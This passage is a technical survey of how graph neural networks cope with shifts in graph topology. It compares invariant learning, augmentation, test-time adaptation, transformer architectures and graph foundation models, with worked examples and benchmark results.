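Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on the training graphs. Other methods change that objective, alter the training graphs, or adapt the trained model to the new network. Their results under topology shifts are inconsistent. On GOOD-Motif, three well-known methods have scored from 17 points above ordinary training to 12 points below it, depending on the study.

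The methods also differ in what they need from the network where the model will run:

| Method | What it changes | What it needs from the new network |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant learning | The training objective | Nothing |
| Augmentation | The training graphs | Nothing, but someone must anticipate the kind of shift |
| Matching coarsened graphs | The training objective | Nothing |
| Pretraining on pattern trees | The message-passing layers | Unlabelled graphs like the new ones |
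| Test-time adaptation | Some of the weights, or the strength of the edges | The new graph and its node features, without labels |
| Unsupervised prompting | The model's inputs | Unlabelled graphs from the new source |

### The argument for invariant learning

An environment is a group of training graphs from similar conditions, such as molecules of similar size. The argument for invariant learning has three steps:

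1. Some part of each graph determines the right answer in the same way in every environment.
2. The training environments differ enough to reveal which part that is.
3. A model that relies only on that part will therefore be accurate in new environments.

In GOOD-Motif, the motif is the part that determines the answer, and the base graph is irrelevant.

A shortcut usually works better in some environments than in others, so a model that relies on one has uneven errors. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, therefore penalise unevenness. If R(e) is the model's error in environment e, training minimises

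variance of R(e) + β × mean of R(e)

where β sets how much average accuracy counts. VREx, a general method from outside graph learning, uses the same idea when the environments are known. IRM, another general method, looks for a representation of the input for which the same final classifier is best in every environment.

### An example with two environments

This example simplifies one from Wu and colleagues. Suppose the correct output at a node is y = a + noise, where a is a stable feature, and both a and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1. The node's rescaled degree is s = y + further noise. The further noise has variance 1 in environment A and 3 in environment B, so degree predicts y less reliably in B. The model predicts y as w₁a + w₂s.

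| Model | w₁ | w₂ | Squared error in A | Squared error in B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.012 |
| Stable feature only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always predicts zero | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In a new network where the degree noise has variance 20, the first model's error rises to 2.67, while the second model's error stays at 1.

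The result depends on β. At β = 0.01, the objective is lower for the second model, which uses the stable feature (0.010, against 0.019 for the first). At β = 0.1, it is lower for the first model, which uses the shortcut (0.079, against 0.100 for the second). Even at β = 0.01, the best possible weights still include about 0.14 on the degree. Wu and colleagues state that the variance alone is smallest only at the correct weights, but here the model that always predicts zero also has a variance of 0, so the mean is needed to rule it out.

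The stable model, which doesn't use the shortcut, performs worse in both training environments and in any new network where the degree noise has a variance below 5. Invariant learning helps only if the shortcut becomes much less reliable.

### Making environments from one graph

Many node-level tasks have a single training graph, and with one environment the variance is always zero. Wu and colleagues' method, EERM, creates more environments by editing the graph:

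1. Several generators each add and delete a limited number of edges, which gives several versions of the graph.
2. The graph neural network makes predictions on every version, and EERM measures its errors against the original labels.
3. The generators learn to make the errors as unequal as possible. Edges are either present or absent, so the generators learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.
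4. The graph neural network learns to reduce both the variance and the mean of the errors.

EERM needs no data from the new network, but it assumes that its edits to the training graph don't change the correct outputs. That may be reasonable for predicting a paper's topic in a citation network, but it is wrong for predicting voltages in a power grid, because adding a line changes them.

In one test, Wu and colleagues trained on Facebook networks from three universities at a time and tested on three others. Their method, EERM, beat ordinary training in eight of nine comparisons, by an average of 1.4 percentage points across all nine. But every score was between 50% and 57% on a two-class task, so neither method had learned much that carried over to the new networks.

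On a citation network, EERM raised the accuracy of one architecture, GPRGNN, from 41.5% to 44.9% on papers from 2018 to 2020. It slightly lowered the accuracy of another, GraphSAGE, on papers from 2014 to 2016. The features of papers can change over time as well as their links, so these results don't isolate the effect of topology.

### Where the argument can fail

In some tasks, the answer depends on the whole graph. Every edge matters when counting edges, and every line in a power grid can affect the voltages. The physical law stays the same across power grids, but a method that searches for a stable subgraph can't isolate it. Even when part of the graph does determine the answer, a method may extract the wrong part. *Enhancing Distribution and Label Consistency for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that extracted subgraphs may not keep a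 consistent relationship with the label.

The training environments may also fail to reveal the stable part. Gui and colleagues say the differences between training environments should resemble the shift from training to testing, though they can be smaller. If the degree noise had variance 1 in both A and B, the two errors would be equal for every model, and the penalty would have no effect. Editing edges may not reproduce how a real network will change. When Wu and colleagues tested EERM on Bitcoin transactions, both EERM and ordinary training performed worse after a dark market shut down, an event that they say could not have been predicted from the training data.

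Finally, a model can rely on the right part of the graph and still give the wrong answer. Yehudai and colleagues' edge-counting networks needed only the degrees, but they failed on degrees they hadn't seen. Message passing also mixes the stable part with its surroundings, since a motif's nodes receive messages from the base graph. Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in a new environment, but it assumes that the network's representation leaves out no more information about the answer there than in training, which is much of what a user would want to know.

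### Comparison with ordinary training

Gui and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training in 2022. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025) and Niv and Rabin's *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025) repeat part of the comparison. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training under covariate shifts and how many points higher or lower three other methods score. Coral, the third method, makes the network's representations statistically similar across environments.

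| Shift | Study | Ordinary training (%) | IRM | VREx | Coral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base graph | Gui and colleagues | 68.7 | +2.0 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| Motif, base graph | *Raising the Bar* | 60.9 | +4.0 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Motif, base graph | Niv and Rabin | 47.2 | −6.2 | −12.1 | +7.3 |
| Motif, size | Gui and colleagues | 51.7 | −0.3 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| Motif, size | *Raising the Bar* | 46.6 | +7.9 | +9.2 | +9.2 |
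| Motif, size | Niv and Rabin | 37.2 | −1.3 | −0.2 | +17.0 |
| Digits, colour | Gui and colleagues | 28.6 | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Digits, colour | *Raising the Bar* | 26.6 | +3.0 | +0.5 | +2.6 |
| Digits, colour | Niv and Rabin | 28.7 | −0.6 | −2.7 | −2.7 |

The first six rows are structural shifts, and the last three are feature shifts. No method beats ordinary training in every row. Coral comes closest on the structural shifts, where it does worse than ordinary training in only one row, by less than a point.

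The score for ordinary training on the base-graph shift also varies by more than 20 points between studies, which is more than the effect of any method in the table. The way the studies chose checkpoints can't be the main reason. Niv and Rabin used in-distribution data and Gui and colleagues used shifted data, but in Gui and colleagues' own results this choice changed ordinary training's scores on the Motif shifts by at most 1.3 points. Niv and Rabin's network also had a virtual node (an extra node linked to all the others), which Gui and colleagues left out for Motif. Details of the network and its settings may matter more than the training method.

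The scores also vary widely by chance. *Raising the Bar* reports standard deviations on the size shift of 7.1 points for ordinary training and 9.4 for VREx, so VREx's gain of 9.2 points is weak evidence that it helps. Some methods designed for graphs did better on the base-graph shift. IGM had the largest gain, 13.8 points, with a standard deviation of 8.5.

An invariance penalty can also make predictions worse. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) reports an error of 0.584 for IRM and 0.233 for ordinary training when predicting a property of molecules under a covariate shift in size. Gui and colleagues had found almost no difference on the same dataset and shift, with errors of 0.240 and 0.243.

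### When an altered graph keeps its label

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training graphs. The simplest version deletes random edges. Deleting 20% of the edges from graphs with an average degree of 10 lowers the average to 8, so the network trains on nodes with fewer neighbours. But deleting edges never gives a node more neighbours, so it can't prepare a network for higher degrees or for an added power line.

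An altered copy of a training graph keeps its label only if the change doesn't affect what determines that label. In GOOD-Motif, deleting an edge from the base graph is harmless, but deleting one from a cycle motif turns the cycle into a path and makes the label wrong. When the label is the shortest distance between two nodes, deleting an edge changes it only if every shortest path between them uses that edge. Wang and colleagues warn that small changes to a molecule can greatly alter its chemical properties and may produce an unrealistic molecule.

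Engineers can often avoid this problem by calculating new answers, as PF∆ does for grids with outages. The power-balance loss also avoids it, so it should work well with branch perturbation. More variety isn't always better, though, as Ye and colleagues found with graphs that exceeded their models' capacity.

Mixup combines two training examples and their labels in the same proportions, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other. The version in these tests mixes the network's internal representations, since two graphs have no obvious average. These are its differences from ordinary training, in points:

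| Study and type of shift | Motif, base graph | Motif, size | Digits, colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and colleagues, covariate | +1.4 | −0.3 | −2.1 |
| Gui and colleagues, concept | −3.8 | −2.9 | −1.9 |
| Niv and Rabin, covariate | +1.8 | +2.4 | −2.7 |

Mixup brought small gains on most of the covariate shifts in structure but lost accuracy on every feature shift.

The method in *Graphs Generalization Under Distribution Shifts* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first replaces the part of each node's features that it attributes to the environment, then edits edges much as EERM does. The paper reports better results than competing methods when features and wiring shift together.

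### Extrapolating beyond the training range

Mixing produces examples between the training examples. To go beyond them, Li, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Structure Extrapolation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend the line that joins two feature values:

x_new = x₁ + c(x₂ − x₁), with c > 1 or c < 0

With values of 10 and 20 and c = 1.5, the new value is 25. The method applies this calculation to features it classifies as irrelevant to the label.

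For structure, G-Splice joins several training graphs, or pieces of them, with new edges (bridges). One network predicts how many bridges to add, and another generates them. The new graph's label is the average of the labels of the components that contain a label-determining part. For example, a house motif spliced to a bare ladder is still labelled house, while a house spliced to a cycle is labelled half house and half cycle.

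This rule fails for some tasks, such as deciding whether a graph contains a triangle. Joining a graph with a triangle to one without produces a graph that contains a triangle, but the rule gives it a label halfway between yes and no. Li and colleagues argue that their assumption holds for a wide range of graph classification tasks, and they report consistent improvements across several shifts.

G-Splice needs no data from the new network, but the training graphs must have environment labels that indicate the kind of shift to expect. Li and colleagues argue that these labels are necessary because no method can handle an unknown shift without extra information.

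Splicing also changes a graph's size much more than its average degree. If two graphs with 20 nodes and 30 edges each are joined by two bridges, the result has 40 nodes and 62 edges, and the average degree rises only from 3 to 3.1. Training on spliced graphs is useful preparation for larger graphs with similar neighbourhoods, but not for the denser graphs on which Yehudai and colleagues' networks failed.

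### Matching a graph to a coarser version of itself

SizeShiftReg (2022) simulates a change in graph size during training, without using any data from the test graphs. It shrinks each training graph by merging groups of nodes, and penalises the graph neural network if its representations of the original and smaller graphs differ. Teaching the network to ignore this reduction in size is meant to make it also ignore the increase from small training graphs to large test graphs.

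The penalty only makes sense if merging nodes doesn't change the right answer. Merging neighbouring nodes in pairs turns a ring of six nodes into a triangle. Both are rings, so the penalty suits a task that asks whether a graph is a ring. But the number of edges falls from six to three and the number of triangles rises from zero to one, so the penalty hinders a network that has to count either.

The same condition applies to Levin and colleagues' rules for comparing graphs of different sizes. Their method builds the rule into the architecture, so it holds for every input, instead of encouraging it with a penalty on the training graphs.

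### Why a change in wiring is hard to adapt to

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to an unlabelled target graph without using the original training data. Most general methods of this kind adjust the final classifier. *Matcha* (Bao, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows why this often isn't enough after a structural shift.

They study a simple network that adds γ times the average of a node's neighbours to the node's own features. The graph has two classes, each node has d neighbours, and a share h of them belong to the node's own class. The accuracy of the best classifier is

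Φ( √(d/(d + γ²)) × |1 + γ(2h − 1)| × m )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m measures how far apart the two classes' features are. The best γ is d(2h − 1). With m = 1, the formula gives:

| Graph | d | h | Accuracy with the training value, γ = 10 (%) | Best γ | Accuracy with the best γ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training graph | 10 | 1 | 99.95 | 10 | 99.95 |
| Neighbours of both classes | 10 | 0.5 | 62 | 0 | 84 |
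| One neighbour per node | 1 | 1 | 86 | 1 | 92 |

In the second row, half of the neighbours belong to the wrong class, so averaging over them mixes the two classes. A smaller γ can separate them again, but changing the final classifier cannot. A new classifier can correct for a uniform shift in the features, because such a shift mostly moves the boundary between the classes.

The best γ depends on h, which nobody can measure without labels, so Matcha groups the nodes by predicted class and adjusts γ to make each group more compact relative to the overall spread. On a version of a product network in which neighbouring nodes mostly share a label in training but not in testing, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 69.8%. On networks of Twitch users and of papers, from which Bao and colleagues had deleted some edges between nodes of the same class, the gain was less than one percentage point.

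### Structural alignment step by step

Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation*, adjust the strength of individual edges. Their method, TSA, requires the trained model to come with a small table that gives, for each class in the training graph, the share of neighbours in every class. It then works as follows:

1. The model makes predictions on the new graph, and a general adaptation method refines them.
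2. For each pair of classes, TSA divides the share of such neighbours in the training graph by the share in the new graph, using predicted classes in place of the missing labels.
3. It multiplies the messages between nodes by these ratios, but only where the predictions for both nodes are confident.
4. It learns how much each layer should rely on a node's neighbours, depending on the node's degree. The refined predictions serve as labels for this step.
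5. The model makes new predictions with these weights, and the general method refines them again.

If 20% of a fraudulent account's neighbours were fraudulent in training but 50% are in the new network, TSA multiplies messages from fraudulent neighbours by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and messages from honest ones by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. For a fraudulent account with five neighbours of each kind, the fraudulent neighbours then have a total weight of 2 and the honest ones 8, the same 20:80 split as in training.

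Hsu and colleagues combined TSA with several general methods. One of them, T3A, assigns each node to the class whose typical representation is nearest.

| Shift | No adaptation | T3A | T3A with TSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic graphs, large change in neighbours (accuracy, %) | 61.1 | 59.8 | 81.1 |
| Particle collisions, more background particles (F1, %) | 19.4 | 30.3 | 37.3 |
| Citation networks of other countries, average of ten tests (accuracy, %) | 28.5 | 42.8 | 43.9 |
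| Particle collisions, mainly a feature shift, average of two tests (F1, %) | 68.6 | 69.0 | 69.2 |

TSA helps most on the synthetic graphs, where the wiring changes but the features don't. On the citation networks, T3A alone accounts for 14.3 of the 15.4 points gained, so little of the improvement there comes from correcting the wiring.

TSA requires the whole target graph. Its ratios are defined in terms of classes, so it can't be applied directly to predicting continuous values such as voltages or delays. It also uses one set of ratios for the entire graph, which Hsu and colleagues say can make predictions worse in regions whose structure changed differently from the rest.

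### When the initial predictions are poor

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that TSA's ratios depend heavily on accurate predictions. If the model classifies every account in the new network as honest, every edge appears to join two honest accounts and gets the same weight, so TSA corrects nothing. Wrong predictions can also make neighbours appear to have changed when they haven't, and TSA then distorts a graph that needed no correction. Restricting the ratios to confident predictions helps only if most of those predictions are right.

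On the particle data, a model trained on collisions with many background particles had an F1 of 57.5% on collisions with fewer, without adaptation. TENT, a general method that makes predictions more confident, reduced the F1 to 0.04%, and adding TSA raised it only to 6.1%. TSA combined with T3A instead of TENT reached 57.7%, barely above the score without adaptation.

These methods can still help when a model's initial predictions are poor. T3A improved citation models that started at an average accuracy of 28.5%. On the product network used to test Matcha, TENT alone lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 29.1%, but combining it with Matcha raised accuracy to 68.5%.

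A method can leave the model's weights unchanged and still depend on its predictions. *Freeze, Prompt, and Adapt* (Baghershahi and Medya, 2025) freezes the network and learns a function that modifies its inputs. It makes two randomly altered copies of each target graph and applies the function to one of them. The function learns to make the network's prediction on that copy agree with its confident predictions on the other. The paper reports better results than prompting methods that use labels. But if the confident predictions are wrong, the function learns to reproduce the errors. *USBD* (2026) also uses only the trained model and unlabelled target graphs, and it adapts models that classify whole graphs.

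Without labels, it is also hard to tell whether adaptation has helped. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) finds that existing estimates of a model's accuracy on unlabelled graphs are too inaccurate under graph shifts to use for correcting the model's confidence. An operator who can label even a small random sample of nodes in the new network could use it to compare the model before and after adaptation and keep the better version.

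## Architectures and pretrained graph models

Architecture can affect the performance drop much more than training method does. On one structural shift in GOOD-Motif, a message-passing network lost 45.7 points and a transformer lost 1.1. However, the transformer received extra information about each node's surroundings, and transformers have had no such advantage on several other tests. Models pretrained on several graphs can handle unfamiliar node attributes, but there is less evidence that they can handle unfamiliar topology.

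### Transformers, hybrids and message passing

Niv and Rabin's *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* compares three architectures with roughly equal numbers of parameters, trained on the same graphs. vGIN is a message-passing network with a virtual node. MHA uses attention between all pairs of nodes and no message passing. GPS runs message passing and attention in every layer and adds the results.

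The table gives accuracy on the shifted graphs after ordinary training, with the drop in brackets. Each figure is an average of four runs.

| Shift | What changes | vGIN | MHA | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base graph | Structure | 47.2 (45.7) | 92.5 (1.1) | 92.2 (1.4) |
| Motif, size | Structure | 37.2 (53.7) | 88.3 (4.6) | 84.2 (8.7) |
| Sentences, length | Graph size and words | 69.6 (20.3) | 78.2 (8.0) | 80.9 (5.7) |
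| Digits, colour | Node features | 28.7 (50.1) | 23.4 (23.0) | 87.0 (2.3) |

Only the two Motif shifts are purely structural. The sentence graphs come from a parser, so a longer sentence gives a larger graph but also contains different words. On the digits, MHA drops less than vGIN only because it was already poor in distribution, at 46.4%.

None of the seven training methods that Niv and Rabin tried made up the difference. The best raised vGIN to 58.7% on the base-graph shift and 54.2% on the size shift. A training method can also undo the benefit of a good architecture. VREx cut MHA's accuracy on the base-graph shift to 65.0%.

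Attention may not be the main reason for the lead, because MHA and GPS also receive five numbers per node calculated from random walks. In the usual version, these are the probabilities that a walk starting at the node is back there after one step, two steps and so on. At the top of a house motif, where both neighbours have three links, the probability after three steps is 1/9, because the walk can go round the triangle in either direction. In a five-node cycle it is zero. The encodings therefore reveal triangles, which message passing can't detect in general.

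These five numbers are also MHA's only information about the edges, yet MHA reached 92.5%, so the encodings may already contain much of what the task requires. Niv and Rabin describe adding them only to MHA and GPS. Giving them to vGIN would help test this explanation.

The size of MHA's lead also depends on the baseline. Gui and colleagues' message-passing network scored 68.7% on the base-graph shift, which would reduce the lead from 45 points to 24. On PATTERN, the transformers GRASS and PPGT lost more on new patterns than the message-passing network did, so attention doesn't make models more robust in general.

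Niv and Rabin also measured the distance between each network's internal representations of the familiar and shifted graphs. This measurement needs no labels, so an operator could in principle use it as a warning sign. But a small distance doesn't guarantee accuracy. On the digits, one version of MHA had a distance of 0.038 and an accuracy of 22.7%, while one version of GPS had a distance of 0.073 and an accuracy of 56.4%.

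### Smaller changes to message passing

In an earlier study, *Investigating Out-of-Distribution Generalization of GNNs*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2024) started from a graph convolutional network (GCN), changed one component at a time, and tested each change on 11 node-level splits from GOOD.

Letting the network learn how much weight to give each neighbour, as a graph attention network (GAT) does, improved out-of-distribution accuracy on 10 of the 11 splits. A GCN alternates between transforming node states with learned weights and averaging them over neighbours. Separating these operations helped on 9 splits when all the transformations came first, but on only 5 when all the averaging came first. Removing the final linear layer helped on 8.

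The gains are small on the splits where the test nodes have unfamiliar degrees. These are the accuracies on the degree splits, with drops in brackets:

| Network and type of shift | GCN | GAT | Transform first, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, covariate | 56.1 (18.3) | 56.1 (18.0) | 56.1 (17.8) |
| arXiv, covariate | 59.1 (19.0) | 59.3 (18.8) | 59.3 (18.7) |
| Cora, concept | 62.5 (7.1) | 63.9 (4.8) | 64.1 (4.9) |
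| arXiv, concept | 60.1 (16.4) | 63.1 (12.0) | 65.4 (9.9) |

Neither change reduced the drop by more than half a point under the covariate shifts, but both helped more under the concept shifts. The researchers combined all three changes in a new model, DGAT. Under the covariate shifts, it still dropped 15.0 points on Cora and 17.6 on arXiv, which was most of the original drop.

### Several update functions for mixed degrees

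Lee and Yoon's multi-module network addresses the problem they found when they trained on graphs with two different average degrees. An ordinary message-passing network updates every node with the same function, so that function has to respond correctly to both small and large message totals. If every message is about 1, a node with 3 neighbours receives a total of about 3 and a node with 30 receives about 30.

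The multi-module network has several update functions, so one can specialise in small totals and another in large ones. Lee and Yoon compare this to using different nonlinear functions within one layer of an ordinary neural network, an idea they take from the variety of cell types in the brain. They report better generalisation on several tasks, including estimating the probabilities of interacting variables.

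This helps a network learn from mixed degrees, but it can't make up for degrees that are missing from training.

### The advective diffusion transformer

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Supercharging Graph Transformers with Advective Diffusion*, designed a hybrid specifically for topology shifts. They treat the layers of a network as steps in a continuous process:

dZ/dt = (C + βV − I) Z

Z holds the states of all nodes at time t, and I is the identity matrix. C is the global attention matrix. Its entry for two nodes depends on how similar their starting states are, even if no edge joins them, and each row sums to 1. V represents the observed edges. Its entry is 1/√(d_u d_v) if an edge joins nodes u and v, with degrees d_u and d_v, and zero otherwise. β sets the weight given to the observed edges.

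The name comes from an analogy with salt in a river. Diffusion spreads the salt the same way in every river, while advection carries it with a current that differs between rivers. Attention corresponds to diffusion, and the edges correspond to the current.

The equation has an exact solution:

Z(T) = e^(−(I − C − βV)T) Z(0)

This takes a lot of computation on large graphs. The faster version, ADVDIFFORMER-S, instead applies C + βV to the starting states several times and learns how to combine the results.

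The four-node chain and star show what each term contributes. Suppose node 1 starts at 1 and the others at 0, β is 0.5, and attention is equal between all nodes. Applying C + βV once gives 0.25, 0.60, 0.25, 0.25 for the chain and 0.25, 0.54, 0.54, 0.54 for the star. Attention contributes 0.25 at every node of both graphs, and the edges contribute the rest.

### How much the states change with the topology

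Wu and colleagues bound the difference between training error and error on a new topology by the sum of three terms. The first is the usual term for held-out data from the training source. The second measures how much the node states change when the edges change, and the third measures how much the correct answers change. Architecture mainly affects the second term.

Let x be the size of the change in V. Without attention, the change in the states is at most of order

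x · e^(xT)

This grows exponentially, but the researchers point out that it is only an upper bound, and it is a very loose one. With T = 5 and x = 1, their proof allows the states to change by about 740 times their starting size, but they can't change by more than their starting size because V is symmetric and its eigenvalues are at most 1.

For the full model, their theorem states that suitable weights can reduce the change to the order of any chosen polynomial in x. The proof chooses the attention so that

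C = C̄ − (β + ε)V

where C̄ doesn't depend on the edges and ε is tiny. Adding βV then leaves C̄ − εV, so the model almost ignores the edges. Its states are stable, but that is no help in a task such as power flow, where the correct answer changes with the wiring.

The construction also requires the attention to reproduce V from the node features. The researchers describe these features as staying the same when the topology shifts, so they can't reveal which edges the test graph has lost or gained. One step of the proof also needs e^(εx) to be no larger than a power of x, which is impossible when x is below 1, because the exponential is at least 1 and the power is less than 1. The theorem is therefore weak support for the design, and the experiments matter more.

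### Experiments with advective diffusion

The synthetic tests use block-model graphs of 1,000 nodes. Each model is trained on one graph and tested on ten others, whose edge probabilities or numbers of groups differ progressively more from those of the training graph. In one series, the average degree rises from 28 to 64. The error of the advective models stayed nearly constant, while the error of models that use only the edges grew faster than the change in topology. A model with attention alone was also stable but less accurate.

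These tests suit the new model unusually well because the correct answers are the sum of the outputs of a random graph convolutional network and a random attention network. The model combines local and global terms in the same way.

The real datasets are a harder test. In the citation network, the training graph contains papers up to 2014 and has an average degree of 5, compared with 13.8 for the graph that includes papers from 2020. The Twitch models train on the German network and are tested on five others. The protein models train on six networks and are tested on five new ones.

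| Model | Papers from 2020 (accuracy, %) | Twitch (ROC AUC, %) | Protein activity (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network, no edges | 46.8 | 61.1 | 0.67 |
| GCN | 46.5 | 59.8 | 1.31 |
| GPS | 46.5 | 62.1 | 0.67 |
| ADVDIFFORMER-S | 49.6 | 62.5 | 0.57 |

ADVDIFFORMER-S was the best of the four on every task, but it beat a network that ignores the edges by only 2.8 points on the papers and 1.4 on Twitch. GPS, which led vGIN by 45 points on GOOD-Motif, did no better than the GCN on the papers. Even ADVDIFFORMER-S's largest relative gain, on protein activity, is little evidence about topology. The edges were apparently of no use for that task, since setting β to zero could give the best results.

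On the papers, accuracy fell to 48.0% without the attention term and to 47.1% without the edge term. The papers' features may also have changed over time, as in the EERM tests. Wu and colleagues give no held-out score from the training period, so the drop in accuracy between that period and the test period cannot be calculated.

### What a model must share with a new graph

All these models require test graphs to have the same features and the same kind of output as in training. A graph foundation model is pretrained for use on other graphs, where both may differ. A weight matrix built for five features can't be applied to twelve, and a model trained to assign papers to topics has no output for fraud.

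*ZeroG* (2024) distinguishes zero-shot recognition of new classes on the same graph from zero-shot transfer to a new dataset. Only transfer to a new dataset can involve an unseen topology in the sense used here, and it may also involve new features and classes. Link prediction avoids the problem of new classes because the task is always to predict whether an edge exists.

A test described as zero-shot may still use labels. *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models* (2026) criticises existing node-level tests for using labelled data from the pretraining graph, which it says violates the definition of zero-shot prediction.

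### STAGE and unseen attributes

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Generalization of GNNs over Distinct Attribute Domains*, deal with unfamiliar features by replacing their values with probabilities. Suppose a phone shop has four customers with incomes of $30,000, $60,000, $90,000 and $120,000, who buy phones costing $200, $400, $800 and $1,200 respectively. For the second customer and phone, their method, STAGE, would record that:

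- half of all customers earn $60,000 or less
- in purchases of phones costing $400 or less, every customer earns $60,000 or less.

The difference between one half and one shows that income and price are related. If taller customers buy larger sizes in a clothes shop, height and size can give the same numbers. Converting the prices to another currency doesn't change the numbers, because only the order of the prices matters.

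STAGE calculates such probabilities for every pair of attributes at the two ends of an edge. One graph neural network turns the probabilities for each edge into a vector. A second network then runs on the original graph, using these vectors instead of the attributes. The number of attributes can therefore differ between graphs, though the amount of computation grows with the square of that number.

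Shen and colleagues prove that the output doesn't change if the attributes are reordered or their values change in a way that preserves their ranking. The proof doesn't cover changes to the edges. If the richest customer in the example also buys the $400 phone twice, the second probability falls from 1 to one half. The relationship between income and price seems to disappear, even though no incomes or prices have changed.

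### Separating attributes from topology

In the main test, the models train on four types of shop and predict purchases in a fifth. Another test trains them on all five and uses data from the clothing retailer H&M. The score is the share of cases in which the model ranks the right answer first:

| Method | Held-out shop | H&M |
|---|---|---|
| Common Neighbours, no training | 0.299 | 0.235 |
| Graph neural network, edges only | 0.315 | 0.223 |
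| Graph neural network, attributes as text | 0.323 | 0.230 |
| STAGE | 0.461 | 0.467 |

The network that uses only edges shows how well learned knowledge of topology transfers. It did about as well as Common Neighbours, a simple rule that scores a possible link by how many neighbours its two ends share, so STAGE's large gain comes from the attributes. STAGE kept that gain on graphs with new wiring, which is encouraging. However, the training graphs came from four of the five shop types at a time, and all five types came from the same online store, so the test can't show how STAGE would cope with a larger topology shift.

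STAGE also scored three times as high as an edges-only network trained on H&M itself, but that network is a weak baseline. It scored only 0.155, less than both the untrained rule and the same kind of network trained on other shops.

When STAGE failed to rank the correct answer first on H&M, it usually ranked it far down the list. Its average of 1/rank was 0.470, barely above its 0.467 share of first places, so the remaining cases added almost nothing to the average. Common Neighbours had an average of 0.318 and a 0.235 share of first places, so its near misses were much more common.

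On a node-level task, STAGE, trained on one social network, predicted gender on another with 65.2% accuracy. The edges-only network scored 56.4%, and guessing would score 50%.

### Whole graphs held out in 2026

*To Learn is to Wander* (2026) reports the broadest recent test, evaluating a pretrained model called Wander on 26 graphs from different fields. It includes a demanding baseline, a GCN trained and tuned separately for each graph. Wander averaged 68.2%, close to GraphPFN, the strongest of the pretrained models for this task. Most of these models learned from synthetic data, so pretraining doesn't necessarily require a huge collection of real graphs. An average over 26 graphs can still hide serious failures on some of them.

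Results can vary widely when models get only a few labelled examples from the new graph. *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models* (2026) gives models one labelled example per class. UniGraph2 scored 2.2% on one unseen dataset and 58.6% on another. On a third, it averaged 52.2% with a standard deviation of 30.4 points, so an operator could hardly predict how well it would work.

*Can Graph Foundation Models Generalize Over Architecture?* (2026) presents GOBLIN, a model that adapts how information spreads between nodes to suit each new graph. GOBLIN trains on the Cora citation network, then chooses among ways of combining information from nearby and distant nodes. The tests cover 25 standard graphs and road networks of up to 600,000 nodes, where the answer can depend on junctions 16 steps away. GOBLIN chooses by measuring accuracy on some labelled nodes, so the method isn't strictly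 zero-shot. But it addresses a real limitation, because a pretrained network with a fixed reach of four steps couldn't solve a task that depends on nodes 16 steps away, however many graphs it was trained on.

The best evidence that scale helps comes from link prediction. On one task in *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models*, a frozen pretrained model beat every graph neural network trained on the task's full data, by 10.1 points. The pretraining data did not overlap with the task data. A comparison with a simple rule such as Common Neighbours would also be useful, given how well it did against trained networks on H&M.

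### Whether more pretraining would be enough

More varied pretraining can help when it adds structures similar to those in the new graph. Shen and colleagues found that STAGE improved as they increased the number of training shops from one to four, and its worst results improved too. The number of graphs is a poor measure of variety, because a million sparse graphs may not contain a single hub like those in a social network. The grid foundation models often did worse than the DC approximation on unseen grids despite their pretraining.

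Some failures would remain even with unlimited pretraining data. Suppose two networks have identical edges and features, but neighbours usually share a label in one and have opposite labels in the other. A frozen model gives the same predictions for both, so it must be wrong on at least one. To tell the two apart, it needs some labels or a description of the task. More pretraining can't supply missing inputs either, such as the line lengths that LUMINA never receives.

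When the rule governing a network's behavior is known, building it into the model, as RouteNet-Fermi does with its delay formula, may take far less compute than pretraining. Social networks and online shops have no such formula, so pretraining is more useful there.

A direct test of the claim would pretrain the same architecture on increasing numbers of graphs, freeze it, and measure its accuracy on whole networks chosen for unfamiliar wiring. The features and task would have to stay the same. STAGE's experiment with one to four shops comes closest, but its test shops differ mainly in their attributes.
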